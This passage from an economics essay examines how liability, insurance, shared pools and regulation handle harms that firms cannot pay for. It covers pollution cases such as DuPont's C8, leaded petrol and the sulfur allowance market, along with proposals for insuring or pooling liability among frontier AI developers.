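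This probably happened because the law brought in insurers, who charged the worst firms more than they could afford. An insurer that pays out on a bond also tries to recover the money from the firm, so a firm with a bond can still lose money.

### Moving the danger to someone who cannot pay

A firm with plenty of assets can contract its dangerous work out to a small firm with few. If the work exposes workers to hazards that cause disease much later, such as carcinogens, the small firm may have closed by the time they fall ill. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied this problem by analysing the entry of small firms into the US economy between 1967 and 1980. They linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in how fast small firms entered risky industries.

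Boomhower objects that comparisons between industries can reflect other differences between them. Growth in the number of small firms would not prove evasion either, since stricter liability can draw in new firms through ordinary competition even if all of them could pay for the harm they caused. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compared American states over time and found that strict liability made pollution releases less frequent and less severe. It also found that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, though their number had not necessarily grown. The evidence that liability creates many small, disposable firms is therefore weak.

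There is better evidence that existing hazards end up with small firms. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four states from 1992 to 2023. About 8 percent changed operators in a typical year, and the least valuable wells went disproportionately to firms that were worth little. Among wells that had stopped producing, those that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later. Some of these sales make sense because a small firm with low costs can keep an old well producing for longer, but that doesn't explain why wells that have stopped producing stay unplugged.

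A company can also keep the dangerous plant but put it in a subsidiary. If the subsidiary goes bankrupt, the parent company usually doesn't have to pay its debts. Under the US Superfund law, however, some federal courts used to make a parent pay to clean up toxic sites if it controlled, or could control, the subsidiary that polluted them. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting facility itself.

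The ruling changed the law in places where courts had been strict with parent companies, but changed little where courts had already been lenient. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) compares plants in the two kinds of place across 6,953 parent companies, matching plants that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. Over the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents gained protection released 5 to 9 percent more toxic waste on land and made 15 to 17 percent fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution. Output and employment didn't measurably change, so the extra pollution came from less care rather than more production.

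The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries closer to insolvency, as Shavell's model predicts. It was fairly modest, and most plants kept most of their controls, perhaps because other rules still applied or because their subsidiaries had enough assets to lose. The sums at stake can be large. The government has brought Superfund claims of $4.8 billion against Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion against Asarco and $2.1 billion against Chemtura. All three companies filed for bankruptcy, and the government recovered only a fraction of what it claimed.

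Large unpaid obligations can even protect a firm from its regulator. Macey, Baer and Drall (2026) found in *Too Liable To Regulate* that regulators hold back from enforcing cleanup laws against some fossil fuel companies, apparently because they fear that enforcement would bankrupt the firms and leave taxpayers to clean up their wells and mines. Fines that would make a financially healthy firm behave better are therefore not a credible threat to the firms most likely to leave sites uncleaned.

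### A firm that could have paid

DuPont, by contrast, had enough money to pay for a lot of harm when it decided to keep releasing PFOA, which it called C8. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, asked whether the company's managers had made a mistake and concluded that they had not, if their goal was to make money for shareholders.

Internal documents from the later lawsuits show that DuPont's executives knew the legal and medical departments would recommend ending the use of C8, but that the business side overruled those departments. DuPont doubled its emissions and did not build an incinerator that would have greatly reduced them, according to *Is Pollution Value Maximizing?* (2017), a summary of an earlier version of the study.

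Executives thought that replacing or dropping C8 would put $100 million to $200 million of profit a year at risk. Shapira and Zingales convert this to a total of $1.1 billion and estimate the health costs of the pollution at $350 million, Chicago Booth reports. Taken at face value, these figures mean that stopping would have cost DuPont more than the harm, so they do not show that it should have stopped using C8. The case against DuPont depends on the incinerator, which would have prevented much of the harm while letting the company keep the product.

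Shapira and Zingales calculated that a DuPont manager who foresaw every later legal cost would still have chosen to pollute if he thought the chance of being caught was below 19 percent. If that threshold is a simple break-even point, the legal costs were about five times what DuPont saved by polluting. The saving was still worth the risk because few outsiders knew about the chemical.

Delay made the gamble more attractive, which *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* treats as the key to the case. Suppose a firm can earn 7 percent a year on its money and would have to pay damages of 100 in thirty years. Setting aside 13 today would cover them. The firm would therefore lose money by spending 20 today on a precaution that prevents all of the harm, even if it were certain to be caught. If the firm has an even chance of being caught, the precaution is worth less than 7 to the firm.

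Courts could correct for the delay by charging interest from the day of the emission, at the rate the firm earns on its own investments. Undiscovered harm is harder to correct. DuPont had set a limit of 1 part per billion for PFOA in drinking water, found far more than that in several samples and did not tell the public, so outsiders had little chance to react. Heavy penalties for hiding such findings might deter firms more than larger damages thirty years later, because firms would face the penalties sooner. One case cannot show how common such concealment is, particularly one that Shapira and Zingales studied because lawsuits, regulation and reputation had all failed.

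### Remedies and their weaknesses

The simplest answer to firms that cannot pay is to keep them out. In the example with 1,000 of harm, requiring every firm to own at least 45 would make the remaining firms take care. But it would allow projects that do more harm than good. Even a careful project costs society 14, while a firm with exactly 45 expects to spend only 4.45 on care and damages, so it would accept a project that earned 5.

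Requiring firms to hold assets of 1,000 would solve this but exclude some that should be in business. Shavell's 1986 paper describes a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage but whose expected damage is only about $100,000. A firm willing to pay $100,000 to run the plant should be able to, even if it doesn't own $2 million. In his 2005 model, the best minimum asset requirement is always below the full harm, and sometimes there should be no minimum.

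Compulsory insurance lets that firm enter the market, because the firm pays the expected harm as a premium. If the insurer can check whether the firm takes care, it charges 10 if the firm does and 100 if it doesn't, so the firm spends the 4 on care. If the insurer can't check, insurance can make accidents more likely. A firm with assets of 200 takes care when it has no insurance. With full cover, it loses nothing in an accident, so it saves the 4 by not taking care. The insurer expects this and charges it 100.

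Insurers also have to be willing to sell coverage. When Congress passed the Superfund law in 1980, a few American insurers covered pollution, and by 1983 at least a dozen did. By the end of 1984 London reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had pulled out. About eight pollution insurers were left worldwide, and only two of them covered heavy risks such as chemical plants, according to *Environmental Risk Management Through Insurance*.

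Small oil companies have had similar trouble. The head of M&K Oil told a reporter that nobody would sell his firm even a $25,000 bond, so it had to put up the cash itself. The Biden administration had raised the requirement to $500,000. The Trump administration reversed the increase, but Wyoming went ahead with a state bonding pool for its producers, which Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming 'Future-Proofs' Oil And Gas Industry With Nation's First Bonding Pool* (2026) describes. If no insurer will sell coverage, requiring insurance amounts to a ban. That may be the right result for a very dangerous activity, but insurers also refuse when they can't estimate a risk.

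The law can instead hold a firm's parent company or lenders liable. Akey and Appel's results suggest that parent liability reduces pollution. It works only if the parent has money of its own and some control over the plant, and it doesn't help with a well that the parent has sold to an unrelated buyer. Lender liability gives lenders a reason to inspect the firm before lending, but it also makes them charge more interest, which leaves the firm with less to lose.

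Owners may respond by having the firm borrow against all its assets, so that lenders get paid before victims. Boomhower notes that American law makes this difficult for environmental damage, because lenders who seize a polluted site risk having to pay for the cleanup. Shavell also mentions prison, which can deter managers whose firm has no assets left to lose, though criminal punishment is expensive for society.

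### The shared pool for nuclear accidents

American nuclear operators cover accidents through private insurance and a shared pool. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress first passed in 1957, the operator of each large reactor site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the large reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million for each reactor, in instalments of no more than about $25 million a year. With about 95 reactors, the pool comes to roughly $15 billion. These amounts date from 2023 and 2024. The operators owe nothing beyond the insurance and the pool, and Congress decides what to do about any remaining damage.

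A pool gives firms a reason to care about each other's accidents. Suppose ten firms each own 30, and if one causes the accident that does 1,000 of harm, the other nine must also pay everything they have. By itself, that firm has no reason to spend 4 on care. But the other nine have 270 at stake, and care would cut their expected loss from 27 to 2.7, so as a group they would pay the 4 or force the firm to spend it. Each of them gains only 2.7, so they have to act together, and they have to be able to see whether the firm is careful.

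It is hard to tell whether the nuclear pool has worked this way, because the government also licenses and inspects every reactor. The fees the government charged for its own promise to cover losses gave operators poor incentives. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that the government set these fees by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so an operator could lower the fee by building a smaller plant but not by running it more safely.

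### Proposals for AI developers

Several writers want to adapt these remedies to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Ben Gil Friedman cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina did $125 billion of damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. The largest technology companies could probably pay for a disaster the size of Katrina, at least over time, but none could pay for one the size of the pandemic.

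Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts should charge firms that cause smaller accidents for the catastrophes that might have followed. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing 1,000,000 of harm, which it could never pay, and a 1 in 100 chance of causing a related minor accident. The expected catastrophic harm is 100 a year. If courts add 10,000 in punitive damages to every minor accident, the developer expects to pay the same 100 a year. A developer with assets of 20,000 can afford those damages, so it faces the full expected cost before any catastrophe happens.

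Trout has four objections. This use of punitive damages would be new and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Minor accidents related to the catastrophe may be hard to find. Juries would estimate how closely the two are related erratically. And developers might respond to the confusing signal by hiring better lawyers instead of improving safety.

A statute might deal with the novelty, but the shortage of suitable accidents seems more serious. If a model could cause serious harm without a smaller accident first, there would be nothing to charge the firm for beforehand. Weil's approach would also make it very expensive for firms to admit minor accidents, which matters after the DuPont case.

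Trout would have the government insure the risk and charge for it in advance. Every developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power would pay a fee for each training run. Officials would estimate how bad various disasters would be and regularly survey experts, including the developers' own, to estimate how likely each disaster is. To encourage honesty, experts would earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents had predicted. In theory, an expert who believes that most others are being honest then earns the most by being honest too. Developers would still want to understate the danger, so the government could ignore answers from a developer's own experts when setting that developer's fee.

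The government would put the fees into safety research. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add more money to projects with more contributors. Under the usual formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. A project that receives 9 from one developer gets nothing from the government, while a project that receives 1 from each of nine developers gets a total of 81, of which the government pays 72. Research that helps every developer would therefore attract the most public money.

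As Trout says, the fee amounts to a Pigouvian tax, so it depends on someone estimating the risk in advance. Paying people for honest estimates does not make the estimates accurate. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts that Ben Friedman cites, the median respondent put the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event at 5 percent, and a tenth of respondents put it at 25 percent or more. A fee based on the higher estimates would be at least five times as high as one based on the median.

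A fee based only on computing power could also repeat the nuclear mistake, because a developer could lower its bill only by training smaller models. To reward careful developers, the survey would have to cover each company's practices, which outside experts may know little about.

Ben Friedman, then a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, prefers to make the industry pay. If one developer caused a catastrophe it could not pay for, the others would have to cover the rest. Each one's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from factors such as computing power and revenue. He models this on the state funds that pay customers when an insurer fails. Developers would then have a reason to watch each other, share safety tools and agree on standards, and he suggests explicitly exempting this cooperation from competition law.

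As in the example of the ten firms, this works only if developers can see how careful their rivals are, which may be difficult when training runs are secret. It also works only if courts would hold the first developer liable. The pool could still run out, because ten companies together could not pay for a pandemic either, even though they would have much more at stake than one.

Sharing the cost might make each developer less careful about its own models. Friedman's main answer is that the others should pay only once the responsible firm has nothing left. He then hesitates, because the failing firm might be close to an important safety discovery, or a less scrupulous company might buy what remains of it. Similar reasoning stops regulators from enforcing cleanup laws against financially weak oil companies. A developer that expected others to rescue it because of its research would have less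 to fear from an accident.

The most recent proposal is a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, September 2026) argues that existing liability law is inadequate, partly because courts are slow and most cases end in settlements that lawyers draft without an expert investigation of what went wrong. A mutual would put AI developers' own money at risk, enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool money for research.

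Developers could set up a mutual insurer even if ordinary insurers refused to cover them, as happened with pollution in 1984. Its members understand the technology, so they could judge better than an outside insurer whether a company is careful. But the members would be judging themselves, and they would all save money and time if the standards were loose. None of them would pay for catastrophic damage beyond the mutual's funds. Giving outsiders a say in the standards would reduce this problem. So would making membership compulsory, since a company that disliked the rules could otherwise leave.

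### Evidence that would settle the question

The Texas study shows that financial responsibility changes behaviour when accidents are fairly common and insurers can look at a firm's record. AI catastrophes have no such record. The best available test would copy the Texas design by phasing in a pool or an insurance requirement on dates that developers could not choose, then comparing developers already covered with those still waiting. Researchers would have to measure things they can observe often, such as security breaches, testing time before release and safety spending. With only a handful of frontier developers, even a good experiment would give uncertain answers.

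Much also depends on whether outsiders can judge how careful a developer is. If the companies that insurers or a mutual rated as riskier later had more incidents, that would support the proposals that rely on premiums or on members watching each other. If every company paid the same rate whatever it did, the premium would work like a flat tax on building models.

Judging Weil's proposal requires evidence on whether small accidents predict large ones. Incident reports shared by many developers could provide some of this evidence, first by showing whether companies with many minor failures also have more moderately serious ones. The DuPont case suggests also recording how long it takes to trace a harm to its cause, since damages deter a company less if courts take decades to award them.

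None of this would show whether liability can deter a developer from risking human extinction. Trout notes that governments could not pay for extinction either, and nobody would be left to compensate. Charging a developer beforehand could still change what it does, but no one could check the size of the charge against past losses.

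## How well governments have priced and limited harms in practice

If a firm could never pay for the disaster it might cause, a government can charge it for the risk in advance. The government has to introduce the charge in time, set it high enough and keep it in place. American governments have failed at each of these tasks at least once in dealing with lead in petrol, sulfur dioxide from power stations or carbon dioxide, although they also achieved some very large gains.

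### Fifty years of leaded petrol

American refiners began adding lead compounds to petrol in the 1920s. Lead raises the octane level, which stops fuel from igniting too early in the engine, and it cost less than alternatives such as alcohol. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) attributes the choice to lead's low cost and to ignorance of its dangers, which include intellectual disability in children and high blood pressure in adults. But ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because several workers died in 1924 at plants that made the additive, and the US Surgeon General held a conference on its safety the next year. Loeb writes in *Leading the Charge* that many refiners had opposed regulation of lead in petrol since the 1920s, so people must already have been proposing it then.

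The first effective federal rule on lead in petrol came in 1974 and was meant to protect the catalytic converters being fitted to new cars. These remove other pollutants from the exhaust, and lead ruins them. EPA therefore required unleaded petrol for these cars, starting with the 1975 models, and made petrol stations sell it. EPA also planned to limit the average lead content of all petrol from 1975, but postponed this until October 1979.

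In August 1981 the Reagan administration announced a review of the limits on lead in petrol, which was widely expected to weaken them. Makers of lead additives argued that leaded petrol was disappearing anyway, and small refineries were struggling to comply. At first, nearly the whole refining industry wanted the limits gone. But several large refiners had already bought equipment that could replace the lead, and they realised that strict limits without exemptions for small refineries would give them an advantage. New evidence on the health risks appeared in 1982, and that October EPA tightened the rules, setting a limit of 1.1 grams of lead per gallon of leaded petrol.

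To help small refineries, EPA let refiners trade lead credits to meet a limit of 1.1 grams per gallon. Suppose one refinery makes 100 million gallons of gasoline with 0.9 grams of lead in each. It is 20 million grams under the limit and can sell that amount as credits. Another makes 40 million gallons with 1.6 grams in each, so it is 20 million grams over and buys the credits. At a cent a gram, roughly the top of the usual range in the early years, the second refinery pays $200,000. Together they average 1.1 grams. It doesn't matter much which refinery uses the lead, because the harm occurs wherever people drive.

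EPA cut the limit to 0.5 grams in 1985 and 0.1 grams in 1986. Refiners who went below the limit in 1985 could save the difference to use over the next two years. They saved 10.6 billion grams, while EPA had expected 9.1 billion at most. The flexibility also made the rules harder to enforce. Hundreds of service stations found they could earn credits by mixing alcohol into leaded fuel, which lowered its average lead content. EPA had expected reports from about 250 refineries and got about 600 more from these blenders, many full of errors.

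Before it adopted the limit of 0.1 grams, EPA forecast the effects of the change from 1.1 grams:

| Effect in 1986 | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Less medical care and remedial teaching for children | 600 |
| Less of other pollutants | 222 |
| Lower car maintenance and fuel costs | 1,100 |
| Less high blood pressure, and fewer heart attacks and strokes | over 5,000 |
| Cost of replacing the lead | 608 |

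The forecast benefits of cutting lead in gasoline are more than eleven times the cost, but most of them come from lower blood pressure. Without the blood pressure benefits, the ratio is about three to one. Savings on maintenance and fuel go mostly to drivers, who are customers and not outsiders. Excluding those savings too leaves $822 million, which is still more than the cost. The estimate for children is also low, because it leaves out what children with brain damage lose in later life. Later studies looked mainly at costs. Newell and Rogers conclude that letting refineries trade and bank lead credits saved hundreds of millions of dollars compared with holding every refinery to the same limit.

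The limits on refineries accounted for more than half a million tons, or about 36 percent, of the fall in lead from petrol between 1979 and 1988. Much of the rest came from drivers replacing old cars with ones that needed unleaded petrol, also a result of EPA's 1974 rule. Lead emissions to the air in the United States are now nearly negligible, according to *Positive outcomes from U.S. lead regulations, continued challenges, and lessons learned*.

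The phase-out of leaded gasoline worked well once it began, and its main failure was that it started late. EPA calculated that a complete ban in 1988 would cost refiners $149 million and bring benefits of $193 million to $635 million, but it delayed the ban until 1996 to protect older engines that needed a little lead.

Refiners did little to reduce lead on their own. Substitutes existed, but the industry as a whole kept using lead because it was cheaper. The large refiners who defended the limits in 1982 stood to gain from them, as Hewlett-Packard did from stricter environmental controls. Their support was still useful because it split the industry when the government was considering relaxing the limits.

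### A cheap cap on sulfur that was too loose

Sulfur dioxide from coal-fired power stations causes acid rain, and regulation in the 1970s made the problem worse. The government limited pollution in the air near the ground, so utilities built more than 400 tall chimneys, many over 500 feet high, which spread the gas over places tens or hundreds of miles downwind.

In 1990 Congress created a trading programme for sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations, which Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) describe in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*. The government gave power stations allowances to emit a certain number of tons a year. They could sell or save any they didn't use, and paid a fine of $2,000 for each ton their allowances didn't cover. Monitors measured emissions continuously, and nearly every power station complied. The programme began in 1995 with the 263 dirtiest generating units. From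 2000 it covered about 3,200, with a cap of 8.95 million tons a year, half the 1980 level.

Sulfur dioxide emissions from American power stations fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, although coal plants generated 25 percent more electricity. By 2010 emissions had fallen to 5.1 million tons. The reductions cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion a year, well below forecasts. Trading emissions allowances saved an estimated 15 to 90 percent compared with rules that told plants how to clean up, depending on which rules one assumes the government would otherwise have used.

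Some of the programme's low cost was luck. In 1976 and 1980 Congress freed railways to set their own rates. The cost of shipping low-sulfur coal from Wyoming and Montana to the Midwest then fell by more than half, and many plants found it cheaper to switch coal than to install scrubbers. About a third of the emission cuts in the early years would have happened without the programme. A rule requiring a scrubber at every plant might have prevented utilities from switching coal instead.

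The benefits were also partly accidental. Congress wanted to protect forests and lakes, which recovered more slowly than scientists had expected. Studies at the time estimated that the benefits would roughly equal the costs. Later estimates put the benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year, more than 95 percent of it from better human health. Sulfur dioxide forms fine particles that people breathe in, and most of the evidence on how harmful these particles are came after 1990.

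If these benefits came from cutting about 10 million tons a year, the programme's target, each ton avoided was worth roughly $6,000 to $12,000. An allowance sold for $273 in the government's 2004 auction. Plants therefore stopped cutting emissions once another ton would cost them more than a few hundred dollars, although cutting it would have saved society thousands. By this estimate, a policy that economists celebrate priced emissions at less than 5 percent of the damage they caused. The cap still did a lot of good because so many cuts were cheap, but a much tighter one would have done more.

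The Friedmans had expected governments to adjust a charge as they learned. In this case, regulators could use the allowance price to track what the last ton of clean-up cost, but the law did not let EPA change the cap in response.

### How the sulfur market collapsed

In 2002 President George W. Bush asked Congress for a much tighter cap, but the bill never left committee. In May 2005 the EPA tried to get the same result with a rule that made plants in many eastern states hand in three allowances per ton instead of one. Allowance prices rose above $1,200 that year as utilities prepared for the rule.

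In 2006, North Carolina, other states and several utilities sued over the Clean Air Interstate Rule, a federal rule that let power plants trade sulfur dioxide allowances across state lines. The Clean Air Act requires each state to prevent emissions that stop another state from meeting its air standards, but under unlimited trading, a plant upwind of North Carolina could buy allowances and keep polluting. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in July 2008, and the allowance price fell from $315 to $115 in a day. In 2011 the Obama administration issued a replacement that set a separate cap for each state and allowed little trade between them. In the 2012 auction, an allowance sold for 56 cents.

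In this case, emissions kept falling because state caps and other rules took over, but the country lost the cheap way of making the cuts, along with some trust. A utility that cleaned up early and saved 10,000 allowances held about $7 million worth at the 2005 auction price and $5,600 worth in 2012. Firms that remember this have less reason to cut pollution early under the next scheme.

The utilities behaved much as Friedman would have predicted. They burned cleaner coal when it was cheaper, even before the programme started, and built taller chimneys when that was the cheapest way to comply.

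### The price of carbon in 2026

Governments now have 87 policies that put a direct price on greenhouse gases through taxes or tradable permits, according to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026). These policies cover just over 29 percent of global emissions and raised more than $107 billion in 2025. In 2010, such policies covered 7 percent of carbon dioxide emissions, according to Our World in Data's *How much are people across the world paying for their carbon emissions*.

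The average carbon price is nearly $21 a tonne. The US government's last estimate of the social cost of carbon was $190 a tonne, the figure Greenstone and colleagues used to value companies' emissions. The table uses the same ratio of price to damage for the plant from the earlier examples, which does 80 of harm and would lose 30 of profit by running clean. The price for Europe and Central Asia comes from H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*.

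| | Price per tonne | Share of $190 | Equivalent tax on the plant | What the plant does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carbon price (about 71% of emissions) | $0 | 0% | 0 | Runs dirty |
| World average where there is a price | $21 | 11% | 9 | Runs dirty |
| Average in Europe and Central Asia | $68 | 36% | 29 | Runs dirty, just |
| Price equal to the social cost | $190 | 100% | 80 | Runs clean |

Real firms differ, and some will cut emissions at $21. The sulfur programme also achieved a lot with a price that was an even smaller share of the damage, but cheap low-sulfur coal was available then, and a cap held total emissions down. Most of the world's greenhouse gas emissions have neither a price nor a cap of that kind. Prices have doubled over the past ten years. At that rate, the average would reach $190 in a little over thirty years.

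The $21 figure understates what governments do, because they also limit emissions with fuel taxes, subsidies for clean energy and rules for cars and power stations. The $190 estimate is also uncertain. Before the US government abandoned it, some members of Congress doubted that the method followed federal guidance and others thought it underestimated the benefits of cutting emissions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). Still, the estimate would have to be about nine times too high for $21 to be enough.

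Carbon prices are low partly because a country pays the full cost of its own emissions cuts but shares the benefits with everyone else, a problem that charges on imports are meant to reduce. Voter opposition is another obstacle. Canada ended its federal fuel charge in April 2025, and worldwide carbon tax revenue fell by 20 percent that year, largely as a result.

### American rules that did not last

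The US federal government has limited carbon dioxide mainly with rules, and since 2025 it has been removing them. In May 2025 Jeffrey Clark, then the White House's acting regulatory chief, told agencies to stop putting a monetary value on climate damage unless a statute plainly required it. Chemnick (2025), in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*, reports that Clark expected such cases to be "zero to none".

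This matters because agencies compare costs and benefits before they issue a rule. Suppose all of the plant's harm comes from carbon dioxide and a rule makes it run clean. The agency would normally count a benefit of 80 against a cost of 30. Without a value for the damage, its sum includes only the cost, which has much the same effect as assuming the damage is zero. Clark justified the change partly by uncertainty, including about whether humans are changing the climate at all. Greenstone replied that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy, the journalist Lisa Friedman reported. Uncertainty about the damage would normally be a reason to use a range of values.

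On 12 February 2026 EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger public health, the legal basis for regulating those emissions. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) also repealed all greenhouse gas standards for cars and trucks. In September EPA partly repealed the carbon limits on power stations. Massachusetts, California and other states have challenged the vehicle decision, and the case was still pending on 19 November (Jones 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*).

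The courts have stopped some reversals. In June 2026 a federal appeals court refused to throw out the Biden administration's limit on soot, which consists of fine particles like those whose reduction made the sulfur programme so valuable (King 2026, *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*). A rule can also stay in force while officials enforce it less. The Justice Department filed 16 civil suits in cases referred by EPA in the year from 20 January 2025, 76 percent fewer than in President Biden's first year, according to Inside Climate News' *Under Trump, EPA's Enforcement of Environmental Laws Collapses, Report Finds*.

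Congress never passed a law specifically to limit carbon dioxide from cars or power stations, so each administration has worked from its own reading of the Clean Air Act and could introduce or remove limits quickly. By contrast, Congress wrote the sulfur cap into law with large majorities in both parties, and EPA then couldn't tighten it when the health evidence changed. A legislature could get some durability and some flexibility by fixing a minimum level of protection in law and letting an agency tighten it as evidence arrives. Such a law would need the votes that climate bills have lacked.

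A rule is also less likely to be repealed once firms have paid to comply with it. A plant that owns a scrubber has less to gain from repeal than one that doesn't, and it may not want competitors to pollute without paying for controls. This helped save the lead limits in 1981 and 1982. It doesn't always protect a rule, though. EPA repealed the vehicle standards even though they had applied since the 2012 model year.

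Lawsuits for damages might fill the gap, but the Supreme Court is considering whether federal law prevents Colorado communities from suing under state law for climate damage. If federal law does prevent such suits, and the repeals survive, American firms may face neither federal limits on these emissions nor damages for the harm.

### How much lobbying changed a climate bill

Economists had a theory of regulatory capture long before they had good measurements of it. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews the research, with an emphasis on utility regulation. Moss and Carpenter quote Dal Bó's conclusion that evidence on the causes and consequences of capture "is scarce", but add that this is becoming less true.

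The best measurement of lobbying against a limit on harm concerns the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions, with a target of 17 percent below the 2005 level by 2020 and 83 percent below by 2050. The bill passed the House by 219 votes to 212 in 2009, but the Senate gave up on its own version in July 2010. Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy* reports that companies spent over $700 million lobbying on the bill, about 14 percent of all lobbying spending in 2009 and 2010.

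Companies lobbied both for and against the bill, so total spending doesn't show what lobbying achieved. Meng and Rode (2019) used a betting market on whether the bill would become law to estimate how much each company stood to gain or lose. If a company's share price tended to fall when the odds of passage rose, investors thought the bill would hurt it. Meng and Rode then compared these expected gains and losses with each company's lobbying spending. Lobbying by the expected losers was more effective than lobbying by the expected winners. Using a model of the contest between the two groups, they calculated that lobbying as a whole reduced the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points, from 55 to 42 percent according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*. They valued the expected climate damage from this reduction at $60 billion,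 which implies that the bill would have prevented roughly $460 billion of damage.

Even without lobbying, the bill would have had a 45 percent chance of failing. The Democrats lost their filibuster-proof majority after Senator Ted Kennedy died, President Obama gave priority to health care, and conservative opposition was growing. Republican support for such measures had also collapsed, from the 87 percent of House Republicans who voted for the 1990 law that created the sulfur market to the 4 percent who voted for Waxman-Markey in 2009. The 13-point estimate covers one bill and depends on the model, so the direction of lobbying's effect is more certain than its size. Meng and Rode also found that distributing the permit revenue differently could have reduced the opposition.

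Many of the largest companies paid to influence the government while it failed to act. Their positions followed their expected profits closely enough for Meng and Rode to use them in the model. Some firms price their own carbon without a law requiring it, but a firm that does so while lobbying against a general carbon price may do more harm than good.

### Officials who may want a job in the industry

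Most studies of officials who move to industry cover people who have already left, so it is hard to tell whether an official was lenient to get the job or the firm hired someone who already agreed with it.

Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, studied how the prospect of industry jobs affects officials while they are still in government. US law bars senior officials from contacting their old agency on official matters for one year after they leave, and counts them as senior if their basic pay reaches a certain threshold. An official who wants to keep a move to industry attractive therefore has a reason to earn slightly less than that. The researchers looked for people clustered just below the threshold in the records of 23 million federal employees from 2004 to 2021.

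They found such clusters at 13 agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and most other financial regulators. At those agencies, about 32 percent of the officials they studied held down their pay by turning down promotions or accepting smaller raises, and gave up about $7,000 a year on average. Their willingness to give up pay is strong evidence that the prospect of an outside job affects how officials behave.

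The evidence that it makes them lenient is weaker. The 13 agencies impose 51 percent fewer paperwork requirements than other agencies, and those requirements cost companies less. But agencies that attract ambitious people may differ in other ways, and Kalmenovitz and colleagues acknowledge that the same factors could drive both officials' choices about pay and the lighter regulation. They take no position on whether the lighter rules harm the public.

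Patent examiners provide better evidence on decisions, because each one rules on many applications. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that examiners grant significantly more patents to firms that later hire them. Perhaps these examiners liked the firm's kind of work, so Tabakovic and Wollmann also looked at other firms near the one that hired them. Examiners were more generous to those firms too, according to the researchers' summary for the Cato Institute, and an examiner who wants to live in a particular city might try to please several employers there. The patents were also of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them.

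Kalmenovitz and colleagues cite studies that found a different pattern at other agencies, where lenient bank regulators struggled to find private jobs and aggressive trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission were more likely to get them. Firms may want to hire people who have proved to be skilled opponents. Emery and Faccio found that one in three listed American companies employs a former regulator. Companies more prone to cheating received fewer fines after hiring one, while other companies gained nothing on average.

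Stricter rules on job moves might not help much. In a model by Kalmenovitz and colleagues, extending the ban from one year to two would reduce leniency by only 2.7 percent, partly because more officials would hold down their pay to stay below the salary threshold that triggers it. The researchers suggest that any restriction with such a threshold is easy to dodge.

### Tests that would say more about governments

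The policies on lead and sulfur are famous because they worked, while Waxman-Markey is famous because it failed. The successes probably make governments look more reliable than they are. A fairer test would start with all the harms that scientists had identified by some date, such as 1970, whatever happened next. For each harm, researchers could record how many years passed before a government acted, how the cost of the last unit of clean-up compared with the damage it prevented, and whether the rule was still in force twenty years later. Repeating this for several countries would show how much the results depend on the type of government. For technologies that change as fast as AI, the most important figure would be the delay before governments acted.

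Studies of regulatory capture need to measure harm as well as leniency, because an agency with fewer rules may be neglecting the public or avoiding pointless paperwork. Congress could lengthen the ban on former officials contacting their old colleagues at some agencies before others, on randomly chosen dates, as Texas in effect did with its drilling bonds. Researchers could then compare accidents, pollution or fraud in the industries those agencies oversee. An extra year would probably change too little to detect, so the test would need a much longer ban, or one that covered all former officials regardless of salary.

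The American repeals will provide some evidence on what firms do when a limit disappears. If carmakers' new models emit more in the United States but not in countries that kept their standards, the rules were responsible for much of the earlier improvement. If American models keep getting cleaner at the old rate, the firms may be restraining themselves, or their customers may just want to save on fuel. Periods of cheap petrol would help separate the last two explanations, since buyers then care less about fuel. However, carmakers design models years ahead, and the courts may restore the standards before there is much data to compare.

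## Harms that cross borders

The US government was slow to limit lead and sulfur, but it had authority over the refineries and power stations, and the people who would breathe cleaner air could vote. When a plant's pollution crosses a border, the people it harms there can't vote for the government that regulates the plant.

Suppose the first plant's harm of 80 falls equally on ten countries, including its own, and preventing it still costs 30. Its government counts only the 8 of harm at home, so it does not intervene. A tax equal to the domestic harm would be 8, and the plant would pay that rather than spend 30 on prevention.

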